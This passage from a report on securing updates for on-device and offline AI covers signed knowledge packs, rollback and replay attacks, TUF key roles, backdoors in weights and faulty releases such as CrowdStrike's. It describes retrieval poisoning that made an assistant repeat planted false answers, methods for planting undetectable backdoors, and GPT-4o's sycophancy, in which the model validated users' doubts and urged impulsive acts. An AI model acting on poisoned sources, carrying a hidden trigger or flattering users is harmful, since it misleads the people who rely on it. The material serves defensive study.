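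Giving websites free access to the model is less risky than it may sound, because a website supplies its own prompts and does not get the user's private data just by using the model. A site could still use up the computer's battery and processing power, but a usage limit or a visible indicator would address that while keeping automatic updates.

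## Updating an offline assistant: eleven test updates

An AI assistant on a ship, in a factory or at a disaster site may have no internet connection, so its updates arrive only when someone brings them, for example on a memory stick. For *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) built such an assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and cut its software off from the network. They gave it eleven updates, ten of which it was supposed to refuse, and recorded which ones it accepted.

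Each update replaces the collection of documents that the language model searches, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, a company that develops commercial software in this area, but they used open-source software for the experiment and published their code and data. Their checks on the manifest would work equally well for weights, because hashes and version numbers apply to any kind of file in the same way, but judging whether the contents are trustworthy is much harder for weights than for documents.

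### How the assistant uses a knowledge pack

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the language model's prompt. An embedding model converts each passage and each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the question's vector with each passage's by the cosine of the angle between them. It then gives the closest passages, usually three, to the language model with an instruction to answer only from those.

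A release, which the researchers call a knowledge pack, consists of the documents and a searchable index of their embeddings. The test pack had 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The publisher signs a manifest that lists the hashes of the pack's files, much as in OpenSSF's method for signing models.

The Raspberry Pi took 28.8 minutes to compute the embeddings, 4.4 milliseconds to check the signature and hashes of a finished pack, and about 2.7 seconds to load it. So it makes sense for the publisher to build the index on a faster computer and for the device only to check it. But the device then relies on the publisher for the index as well as the documents, and a person can read the documents but not the embeddings.

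### The eleven packs

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared two programs for checking packs. The basic program accepts a pack if any key on the device's list has signed the manifest and all the hashes match. The layered program also requires a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, a signing key that the publisher has not revoked, and the same embedding model as the device's.

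| Pack | Basic program | Layered program | Reason for the layered program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine newer pack | Accepted | Accepted | Everything is in order |
| Passage changed after signing | Rejected | Rejected | The documents do not match their hash |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | The index does not match its hash |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | The key is not on the device's list |
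| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | The sequence number is lower |
| Current pack issued again | Accepted | Rejected | The sequence number is the same |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | The expiry date has passed |
| Pack for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | The models do not match |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | The publisher has revoked the key |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected | The signature does not match the named key |
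| Genuine signature, false content | Accepted | Accepted | Everything appears to be in order |

The basic program stopped only three of the nine attacks on the manifest or files. It caught the changed passage and the wrong index by checking hashes, and it rejected the signature made with the unknown key.

The older pack is a rollback attack. Suppose pack 7 gives the wrong pressure for a valve and pack 8 corrects it. Anyone who kept a copy of pack 7 can offer it to a device that has pack 8. Its signature and hashes are still valid, so only the sequence number shows that it is older than the installed pack.

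Resending the current pack is a replay attack. Installing the same documents twice probably does little harm, but an attacker could resend the pack repeatedly to keep the device busy. An expired pack can be a problem even on a device that has never received a newer one, because the information in the pack may be out of date.

The pack for another embedding model could be sent by honest mistake. The device would convert questions with one model and compare them with passages converted by another, so the closest matches would mean little. Weights can also be incompatible, as with the add-on weights for Chrome's built-in model.

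A publisher revokes a key when it no longer trusts signatures made with that key, usually because someone may have stolen it. The basic program still had the revoked key on its list and had no way to receive notice of the revocation, so it accepted the pack.

The layered program rejected all nine attacks. It took a median of 4.55 milliseconds to check the valid pack, compared with 4.53 for the basic program, so speed is no reason to leave out the extra checks. Each extra check was there to stop a particular attack on the list, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

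### A revoked key under another name

An earlier version of the layered program would have failed one of the nine tests. The device had two keys on its list, the current one and an old one that the publisher had revoked. Each manifest named the key that had supposedly signed it. The program went through two steps:

1. It checked whether any key on the list matched the signature.
2. It checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest.

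An attacker with the old key could sign a manifest that named the current key. In step 1, the program matched the signature to the old key, and in step 2, it found that the current key was still valid. Both checks passed, so the program accepted the pack even though the checks had used different keys.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake while reviewing their work. They changed the program to check the signature only with the key that the manifest names, added this attack to the tests and ran them all again. The original tests had not revealed the mistake because they included a revoked key only under its own name. Other undiscovered combinations may exist in this program or others like it.

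### What the device has to remember

The tests also rely on several assumptions, which the researchers list but did not test:

- Attackers cannot reset the stored sequence number. If they could change it from 20 to 5, for instance by restoring an old backup, the device would accept packs 6 to 19 again.
- Changes to the list of trusted and revoked keys are genuine. Otherwise an attacker could add a key or hide a revocation.
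- The device keeps a separate sequence number for each series of packs. If a repair manual at version 40 shared its number with a safety guide at version 7, the device would reject version 8 of the guide.
- The device loads exactly the bytes that it checked. An attacker who could swap the files between the two steps would bypass every check.
- A power failure cannot interrupt the update at a bad moment. A device that installs a pack but does not save the new number stays open to rollback. One that saves the number first may later reject the pack it failed to install.

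Protected hardware could help with the first assumption by storing a counter that only ever goes up. The others depend mostly on careful programming.

The test setup was also simpler than a real deployment. The researchers generated the signing key on the Raspberry Pi itself, but a real publisher would keep it elsewhere. They isolated the assistant in software, so the tests did not cover dishonest staff or infected memory sticks.

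### Four roles for signing keys

If an attacker has the publisher's current key, the layered program offers no protection, because the attacker can sign a new pack with a higher number. This has happened with ordinary software. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins from August 2008. In one, an attacker broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. In the other, an attacker broke into Red Hat's systems and obtained genuine signatures on malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed its special hardware had kept the key safe, but the attacker did not need a copy of the key to have files signed. Red Hat then had no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting those signatures.

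Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to limit the damage from such thefts. It divides the work of a single signing key among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

- **Root** lists the keys that devices should trust for every role.
- **Targets** lists the hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version number of every targets file.
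- **Timestamp** identifies the current snapshot file, and its own file expires quickly.

TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp key is generally online so that a program can sign a new file at regular intervals. Online keys are the easiest to steal, so TUF gives this one very little power. The other keys can stay offline.

A device looking for an update checks the root file, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and finally the release itself. To prevent rollback, the TUF specification has the device reject any of these signed files whose version number is lower than the one it already has. The snapshot file extends this protection to collections with several parts by listing which versions belong together. For example, if one team signs a model's weights and another signs its documents, the device can detect an attacker's attempt to combine the newest weights with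 last year's documents.

The timestamp file is the main protection against a freeze attack, in which an attacker hides newer releases by repeatedly sending the device old files. If the timestamp file expires after a day, for example, the device detects within a day that it is no longer getting current information. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the update.

### What survives the theft of each key

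The table is based on the analysis by Samuel and colleagues but uses the newer name "snapshot" for the role they called "release". It assumes the attacker can also answer the device's requests for updates.

| Stolen keys | Install malicious files | Hide new releases | Combine old and new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until another signed file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
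| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Yes, until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker with only the targets key can approve a malicious file, but devices will not accept the approval until the snapshot and timestamp files refer to it. An attacker with the root key needs no other key, because the root key can replace all the others. Its owner can therefore require signatures from several root keys, such as three out of five. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least three would be about 0.1%. The risk would be higher for keys kept in the same office or on similar computers, because those thefts would not be independent.

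The benefit of separate roles also depends on where the keys are stored. *PEP 458*, a design for securing Python's public package repository, recommends keeping the snapshot and timestamp keys on the same server as the online keys that approve individual packages. An attacker who breaks into that server can carry out every attack in the table. The maintainers can recover by using the offline root key to revoke the stolen keys. A companion proposal, *PEP 480*, lets developers sign their own packages, so stealing the server's keys is not enough to replace packages from developers whose keys an offline key has approved.

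To replace a key, the publisher issues a new root file. If the root keys change, enough of both the old and the new root keys must sign it. If a device has root file 3 and the publisher reaches file 7 while it is offline, the device later downloads files 4, 5, 6 and 7 in order and checks each against the one before. It can therefore catch up after several key changes without accepting a root file it can't verify.

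A thief with stolen keys can also mount a fast-forward attack by signing a file with an enormous version number, such as one million. Devices then treat the genuine version 21 as a rollback. Once the root file replaces the stolen snapshot or timestamp key, a TUF device deletes its stored snapshot and timestamp files and restarts its version count. A design with a single sequence number, like the one on the Raspberry Pi, needs a similar way to recover.

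In *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices*, Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez and colleagues (2025) propose a system that applies signatures and version control to model weights on sensors that recognise sounds. They have not yet reported tests of it. Their example of a trusted signer is the server that sends out the models, which TUF advises against because anyone who takes over the server could sign a malicious model. The server can also return sensors to an earlier model if a new one is faulty. But if a device accepts only higher sequence numbers, the publisher would have to release the old weights again under a higher number.

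### The IETF manifest

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has specified what an update manifest for small connected devices should contain. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, requires any manifest format to include a signature, a sequence number, and the hash, size, type and storage location of each file. It recommends identifiers for the manufacturer and the kind of device, so that a genuine update for one product cannot break another. An expiry date is optional.

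The manifest can also carry several signatures, so a device could require one from the company that wrote the update and another from the operator who tested it. Unlike TUF's roles, which divide up the publisher's own work, this lets the operator block a release that the publisher signed by mistake, by withholding its own signature.

*CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into a file format. The device checks the sequence number before it follows any of the manifest's instructions. If the newest valid release fails, the device may go back to the next newest, depending on the product's rules. This keeps the device working, but an attacker who can make the newest release fail might be able to force the device back to an older one. In September 2026, the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page showed the draft in the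 publication queue, held up by a missing reference.

### Devices that do not know the date

Sequence numbers keep a device from installing an older version than the one it has, but they do not show how far behind it is. Suppose a device has version 12, an attacker offers it version 15, and the latest version is 20. The device accepts version 15 because it is higher than 12, and with it any faults the publisher has since corrected. Moran and colleagues treat this as a separate threat to devices that have been offline for a long time.

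A freeze attack is even simpler, because the attacker only has to keep new packs away from the device. None of the eleven tests covers this, because each starts with someone presenting a pack to the device. If nothing arrives, a device without a trusted clock cannot determine whether someone is withholding releases or the publisher has not made any.

With a trusted clock, the device can use expiry dates to detect both problems. The clock must always move forward, even after a power cut or an update. If an attacker can set it back, an expired pack looks valid again. The device could reject any clock time earlier than the newest date in a signed file it has accepted, which limits how far back the attacker can set the clock. But this does not measure how much time has passed since that date.

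A device without a reliable clock can show the expiry date to the person installing the update, who probably knows today's date. This does not help if that person is the attacker. In that case, Moran and colleagues suggest checking the time with a trusted server, which an isolated device cannot do.

Publishers also have to choose how long each pack stays valid. If a technician visits a remote site every 90 days, each pack has to remain valid for at least that long, so an attacker could hide a new release for about three months before the device detected it. With a shorter period, the assistant's documents would expire between visits, and it would have to stop answering or continue with a warning. In an emergency, continuing with a warning may be safer. Moran and colleagues recommend that the last release before a manufacturer stops supporting a product have no expiry date.

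### A genuine signature on false documents

The last of the eleven packs was newer than the installed one, unexpired, compatible and signed with the publisher's current key, but it contained 150 false passages. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly with the original pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated it and gave a wrong answer.

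Both programs accepted the pack. The assistant then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

The assistant had three further defences, which check its answers rather than the pack:

- A similarity check makes the assistant decline a question if even the closest passage has a cosine below 0.50. The false passages repeated the questions, so their average was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for ordinary answerable questions.
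- A text check looks for the answer in the retrieved passages. It rejected one of the 14 planted answers.
- A small additional model estimates whether a passage supports the answer. It gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.92 and rejected none of them.

The additional model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones even in the main experiment. A better model would probably not have helped here, because the false passages supported the planted answers. All three defences compare the answer or the question with the documents, which were false.

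The results show that a signature offers no protection if the publisher signs something false. But the attack was large and fairly obvious. The false passages added almost 16% to the collection and filled an average of 2.9 of the three places in the prompt. They all followed a template, so a person reviewing the pack might have noticed them. The results do not show how few passages an attacker would need or how the pack affected other questions.

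This can happen without a stolen key. A dishonest employee could cause it, or an honest one could include a document that somebody else has altered. Malware on the publisher's computer could change the files just before signing. Moran and colleagues recommend preparing important updates on a computer with no network connection, and note that keeping the key in special hardware is not enough if a connected computer can use that hardware to sign anything. They acknowledge that a device has few defences once an attacker controls a publisher it trusts.

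Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the publisher signs a new pack. The publisher can record where each document came from, compare the pack with the previous one and ask the assistant questions with known answers. A second organisation could repeat these checks and add its own signature. A staged rollout could limit the number of devices that receive a bad pack.

### Why weights are harder to check

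A reviewer could read the whole test pack in about eight hours, since 950 passages of about 120 words each come to about 114,000 words. Comparing the pack with the previous version would be much quicker, because it would identify the 150 new passages.

Neither method works for weights. Looking at 3 billion weights for one second each would take 95 years, and the reader still would not know what the model does. A new version can change most of the weights, so comparing it with the old one does not isolate a suspicious change. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis classify weights as impossible for people to audit and document packs as partly auditable. A publisher can also withdraw a single bad pack, while removing one bad behaviour from a model usually means going back to an earlier version or retraining it.

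Testing a model's answers can miss a backdoor, because the backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testing can fail completely. In one of their designs, the attacker builds a digital signature check into the model. Small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, can contain a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Finding a trigger without the attacker's private key would require forging a signature, so no practical number of test questions would reveal the backdoor.

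Someone with the weights might notice the added signature check, so the researchers designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from people who can inspect the weights and the training data. It works for a simple type of model whose training starts with random numbers. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, and finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proof rules out a test that can detect backdoors in every kind of model. The proof does not cover large language models, so it does not show that every backdoor in them is undetectable.

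Practical searches have had some success against less sophisticated attackers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The objective influenced the model's behaviour in many situations, which probably made it easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

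*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for such triggers directly. Language models tend to memorise the examples that attackers use to plant a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tries these fragments as possible triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations and answers. The scanner found working triggers in several kinds of backdoored model with no prior information about the backdoor. It needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it could miss a backdoor such as one that makes a model write slightly less secure code.

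Ersoy and colleagues' experiment showed that further training does not reliably remove an undiscovered backdoor. A publisher can scan its weights before signing them, but a clean result covers only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can recognise. Records of the training data and of everyone who could change the weights also matter because they can expose tampering that no test of the finished model would find.

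## Faulty updates from the genuine publisher

An update can do harm even if nobody has attacked its publisher. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, the security company CrowdStrike and the maker of Jeep cars each released a genuine update that soon had to be corrected. All three would have passed a signature check. The cases differ mainly in how long the publisher took to notice the fault and whether the affected devices could still receive a correction.

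### A model that users liked in testing

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began switching ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

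The problem came from the last part of training, in which a program rates the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals. OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

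The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour before its release. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small number who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Like the training, the A/B test probably missed the sycophancy because it relied partly on users' approval.

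By Sunday, OpenAI could tell something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users didn't have to do anything, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. If it had run on their own devices, each device would have had to restore the old weights, and any offline device would have kept the faulty model.

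OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### A data file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small data files, which told the sensor which suspicious behaviour to look for, skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

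In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could examine how programs on a computer communicate with each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this feature's definition had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first sets of rules all had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

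On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that required a particular value in field 21. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's validation program had approved the file because it assumed the sensor would supply all 21 values. The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike had also not tried the new rules on a working sensor, relying instead on the validation program, a test from March and the success of earlier rules.

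CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then the fault had affected about 8.5 million computers, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed at every restart. Some stayed on long enough to download the corrected file. Microsoft's *KB5042421* describes the manual repair for the others. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only essential software, then find and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key. Microsoft released a USB tool that automated part of this work. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again.

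### Why a model could fail in the same way

The CrowdStrike file was not an AI model. The company's on-device models are part of the sensor program and go through its staged releases. But other publishers send models separately from the program that runs them, as Google does with Chrome. Weights are data that the program has to interpret, and a new set can violate its assumptions about, for example, vocabulary size or the number of layers. A publisher that thinks of a model as "only data" may also release it with fewer checks than a program.

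Something similar happened at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a bot. A file lists the features, or traits, that the model considers. Cloudflare updated this file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network at once. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the file with duplicates. The software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed, so many websites showed error pages for about three hours.

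An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real people. Such a failure is harder to detect than a crash because the program appears to work normally.

### An update that cut the power to moving cars

In October 2025, FCA US, the company behind Jeep, sent an over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The Drive reports that the update was meant to patch the telematics system, which handles the car's wireless communications. Afterward, this system did not always communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then restart while the car was moving, and the car would lose power without warning.

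NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 24,238 cars and estimates that all of them have the defect. The company's records of the problem begin on 10 October. On 14 October, the regulator called to say that it had more than 200 complaints, and the company opened an investigation that day. By 15 October, the company had 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports that might be related, but knew of no accidents or injuries.

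As an interim remedy, FCA US changed a policy on its servers to prevent the loss of power. It also told dealers to stop selling the affected cars, according to FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025). The recall notice, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, shows that the company was still developing a permanent remedy when it wrote to owners on 20 November.

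The update was for the communications system, but it was dangerous because it affected the drive. Tests of the communications system alone could easily have missed this. A new model can cause a similar problem if other software depends on its outputs.

| | GPT-4o | CrowdStrike file | Jeep update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what received it | Users of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million a week | About 8.5 million computers that crashed | 24,238 cars |
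| Time until the first correction | About three days | 78 minutes | Within about a week of the first complaints |
| Who made the repair | OpenAI, on its servers | Often a person at each computer | FCA US, on its servers, as an interim measure |
| Time until full or nearly full recovery | About five days | About ten days | More than five weeks for a permanent remedy |

CrowdStrike reacted fastest, probably because crashes are hard to miss. But its customers had the most laborious repair, because computers that could not start were unable to download a correction.

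### What a first group of devices can reveal

In a staged rollout, the publisher sends a release to a small group of devices, waits, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault strikes each device independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n devices shows at least one failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one device in 1,000 and the first group has 5,000 devices, the chance that at least one device in the group fails is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. On average, five devices in the group would fail. If the publisher sent the same release to 10 million devices at once, about 10,000 would fail.

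| How often the fault strikes | 500 devices | 5,000 devices | 50,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Only with a secret trigger that nobody uses | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 200 complaints about Jeeps came from a fleet of 24,238, a rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a first group of 500 cars would have had about a 98% chance of producing at least one complaint. Loading the faulty CrowdStrike file led almost directly to a crash, so a few test computers with the current sensor would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

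The formula holds only if the publisher waits long enough for the fault to appear. Suppose a fault affects one device in 1,000 over a month, at an even rate. In one day it affects about one in 30,000, and the chance that a group of 5,000 reveals it falls to 15%. The group also has to resemble the other devices. If a model fails only on a certain graphics processor and no device in the first group has one, waiting longer won't help.

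The publisher must also detect the failure. A crashed device may be unable to send a report, so the publisher should treat a device that goes silent as a possible failure.

Worse answers are harder to detect than crashes, because even a good model makes mistakes. Suppose the old model gets 5% of answers wrong and the new one 5.5%. In samples of 5,000 answers from each, the expected number of mistakes is 250 for the old model and 275 for the new one. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 22, so these samples are too small to tell whether the new model is worse. The publisher needs many more answers, but with on-device AI it normally doesn't see any, which protects users' privacy but makes a poor release harder to notice. Publishers can partly make up for this with volunteers who agree to share their conversations, or with statistics that devices combine through secure aggregation.

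A first stage also reveals only what the publisher measures, as OpenAI's A/B test showed.

### A hidden trigger

A staged rollout gives almost no protection against a backdoor with a secret trigger. If nobody in the first group enters the trigger, the backdoor causes no failures there, however large the group is. The attacker can wait until the release has reached everyone before using the trigger.

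The CrowdStrike fault was somewhat like a backdoor, although nobody planted it. It sat in the sensor for almost five months, through several successful releases of rules, until one rule used field 21. CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values instead of wildcards. That works for 21 fields, but a publisher can't test every possible input to a language model, so it has to look for backdoors before it signs a release.

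### When a fix cannot wait

A staged rollout delays good updates as well as bad ones. If a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, every device still waiting for it remains exposed.

A publisher can use a rough calculation to decide whether to release a fix in stages. Suppose attackers take over 1,000 of 10 million devices each day, and a staged rollout would delay the fix by three days. Attackers could take over up to 3,000 devices during the delay, whereas a faulty fix sent to everyone at once could disable all 10 million. If losing a device to attackers is as bad as disabling it, and the stages would catch the fault, staging is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above 3,000 in 10 million, or 0.03%. If attackers take over 500,000 devices a day, the threshold rises to 15%, and stages of a few hours make more sense than stages of a day.

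Publishers therefore usually shorten the stages for an urgent fix instead of skipping them. They can also keep the fix small and, if possible, switch off the vulnerable feature until it arrives.

Emergency switches can cause outages of their own. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, but an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had ever used this switch on the type of rule involved, and that doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves and lasted 25 minutes.

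Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that near-instant changes to the company's whole network are useful but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026, Cloudflare had begun releasing most configuration changes, including data files like the one for its bot model, in stages and reversing them automatically if something went wrong.

According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025), Microsoft now requires companies in its programme for makers of Windows security software to release updates gradually and monitor the results. CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards, and it lets customers decide when and where they receive its data files.

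### Two slots and automatic fallback

A device can protect itself from some bad releases by keeping the old version until the new one has proved that it works. Many Android phones do this with two sets of storage areas, called slots. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the method, which in outline has four steps:

1. The phone runs from slot A while it installs the new version in slot B.
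2. It restarts from slot B.
3. If the new version starts correctly, the phone keeps using it, and slot A becomes the spare.
4. If the new version does not start, the phone returns to slot A.

The update never changes the slot in use, so a power failure during installation leaves a working system. However, the second slot takes extra storage. The Android Open Source Project's *Frequently asked questions* puts the extra space for the operating system at 320 MiB, or about 2% of a 16 GiB device. A second copy of a model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits would take 1.5 GB, or roughly 9% of the same device.

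Automatic fallback helps only if the device can detect the failure. The Jeeps started normally and lost power later, and a sycophantic model loads without any error. A device could test a new model on a fixed set of questions before switching to it, and keep the old one if too many answers are wrong. This would catch a damaged or incompatible model, but would miss faults that the questions don't cover.

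The fallback also has to include data files, because a bad file of rules or weights can break both slots if they share it. Cloudflare now keeps the last good file for its bot model and uses it if the software can't read a new one. If no good file is available, Cloudflare lets visitors through without a reliable score. That is sensible for a website that is meant to stay open, but a model that approves payments should perhaps stop working instead. The publisher has to make this choice for each use before anything fails.

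Windows now has a feature called quick machine recovery for computers that repeatedly fail to start. The computer opens a small recovery system, connects to the network and downloads a fix from Microsoft. The feature is on by default in the Home edition, but Microsoft says that administrators have to turn it on for the Pro and Enterprise editions. Businesses were the main victims of the CrowdStrike outage, so many of the computers that would benefit most may not have it switched on. The recovery system is also an update channel, so it needs the same protection as the ordinary one.

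### Going back to an old version safely

Recovering from a bad release often means returning to an older one, which protection against rollback attacks is meant to prevent. OpenAI avoided this conflict because it controls the servers.

If devices accept only higher sequence numbers, the publisher usually reissues the old model as a new release. Suppose release 7 works and release 8 is faulty. The publisher signs release 9, which contains the weights from release 7. Devices accept it because 9 is higher than 8, but an attacker still cannot make them install the original release 7. A device that has kept the old weights in its spare slot needs to download only the new manifest, which may be less than a kilobyte, instead of another 1.5 GB. Cloudflare ended its November outage in much the same way, by putting an earlier file into its distribution queue as if it were new.

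Automatic fallback needs a different solution, because a device that cannot start the new version may be unable to receive another update. Android lets the phone return to the old version until the new one has started successfully, and only then raises the lowest version the phone will accept. After that, an attacker cannot use the spare slot to bring back an old version.

An update that raises the lowest acceptable version of the bootloader, the program that starts Android, can leave a phone with a spare slot that it is no longer allowed to use. 9to5Google reports that a May 2026 update raised this minimum on Pixel 10 phones. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that the spare slot still contains the older bootloader after the update. If someone then manually installs a build that fails to start, the phone falls back to the spare slot and cannot start from there either,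 unless that slot has already been given an acceptable bootloader.

Restoring an old model also restores its faults. If release 8 corrected a dangerous answer and release 9 restores the earlier model, the dangerous answer returns. The publisher may have to restore the old model anyway and block that answer separately, for instance with a filter or a changed system prompt, until it has trained a better model. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night served a similar purpose while the company prepared to restore the earlier GPT-4o. On users' devices, such a filter or prompt would itself be a release, so it would need a signature, a higher sequence number and at least a short first stage.

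## What laws and standards require of updates

A maker's legal duties when it sends out an update depend largely on the product. In Europe, United Nations rules cover the software in cars, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other connected products. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. ETSI EN 304 223, a European security standard for AI systems, is voluntary. Most of these rules suit ordinary programs better than models, and it is not always clear how they apply to a release that changes only a model's weights.

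### Cars: UN Regulations 155 and 156

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority has to approve each new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that manufacturers want to add functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road. An update could therefore make an approved car break the rules.

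UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers vehicle software updates, and its companion, Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity. Regulation 156 came into force on 22 January 2021. Each regulation requires the manufacturer to run a management system, a set of documented processes for handling updates or cyber risks. According to the software company itemis, a manufacturer needs both systems to get type approval, and authorities usually audit them together because attackers could use an update to get into a car. Regulation 156 also applies to updates that a mechanic installs by cable.

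The manufacturer has to know exactly which software each approved system contains, and can use an identifier called an RXSWIN for this. UL Solutions, a certification company, gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers. The identifier starts with "RX79", followed by a number for that version of the steering software. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and check it against the approval.

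For every update, the manufacturer must assess whether the existing approval still holds. New steering software that corrects a menu label probably doesn't affect the approval. If the software changes how the car steers, the manufacturer may need the authority to extend the approval.

UL Solutions adds that manufacturers must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of updates, and that a car must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or stops partway. The second requirement would not have helped the Jeeps that lost power, because their update installed normally.

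### Other connected products: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as smart cameras and apps, but exempts cars. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that services that run only on a provider's servers are generally outside the act, because a software product has to reach the user, for instance as a download. An app with a built-in model is therefore more likely to fall under the act than a chat service on a website. However, if a camera needs its maker's own server to perform one of its functions, that server counts as part of the camera.

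An annex to the European Union's act requires makers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and test their products regularly. They must also protect a product's data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and distribute updates securely. They have to support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time.

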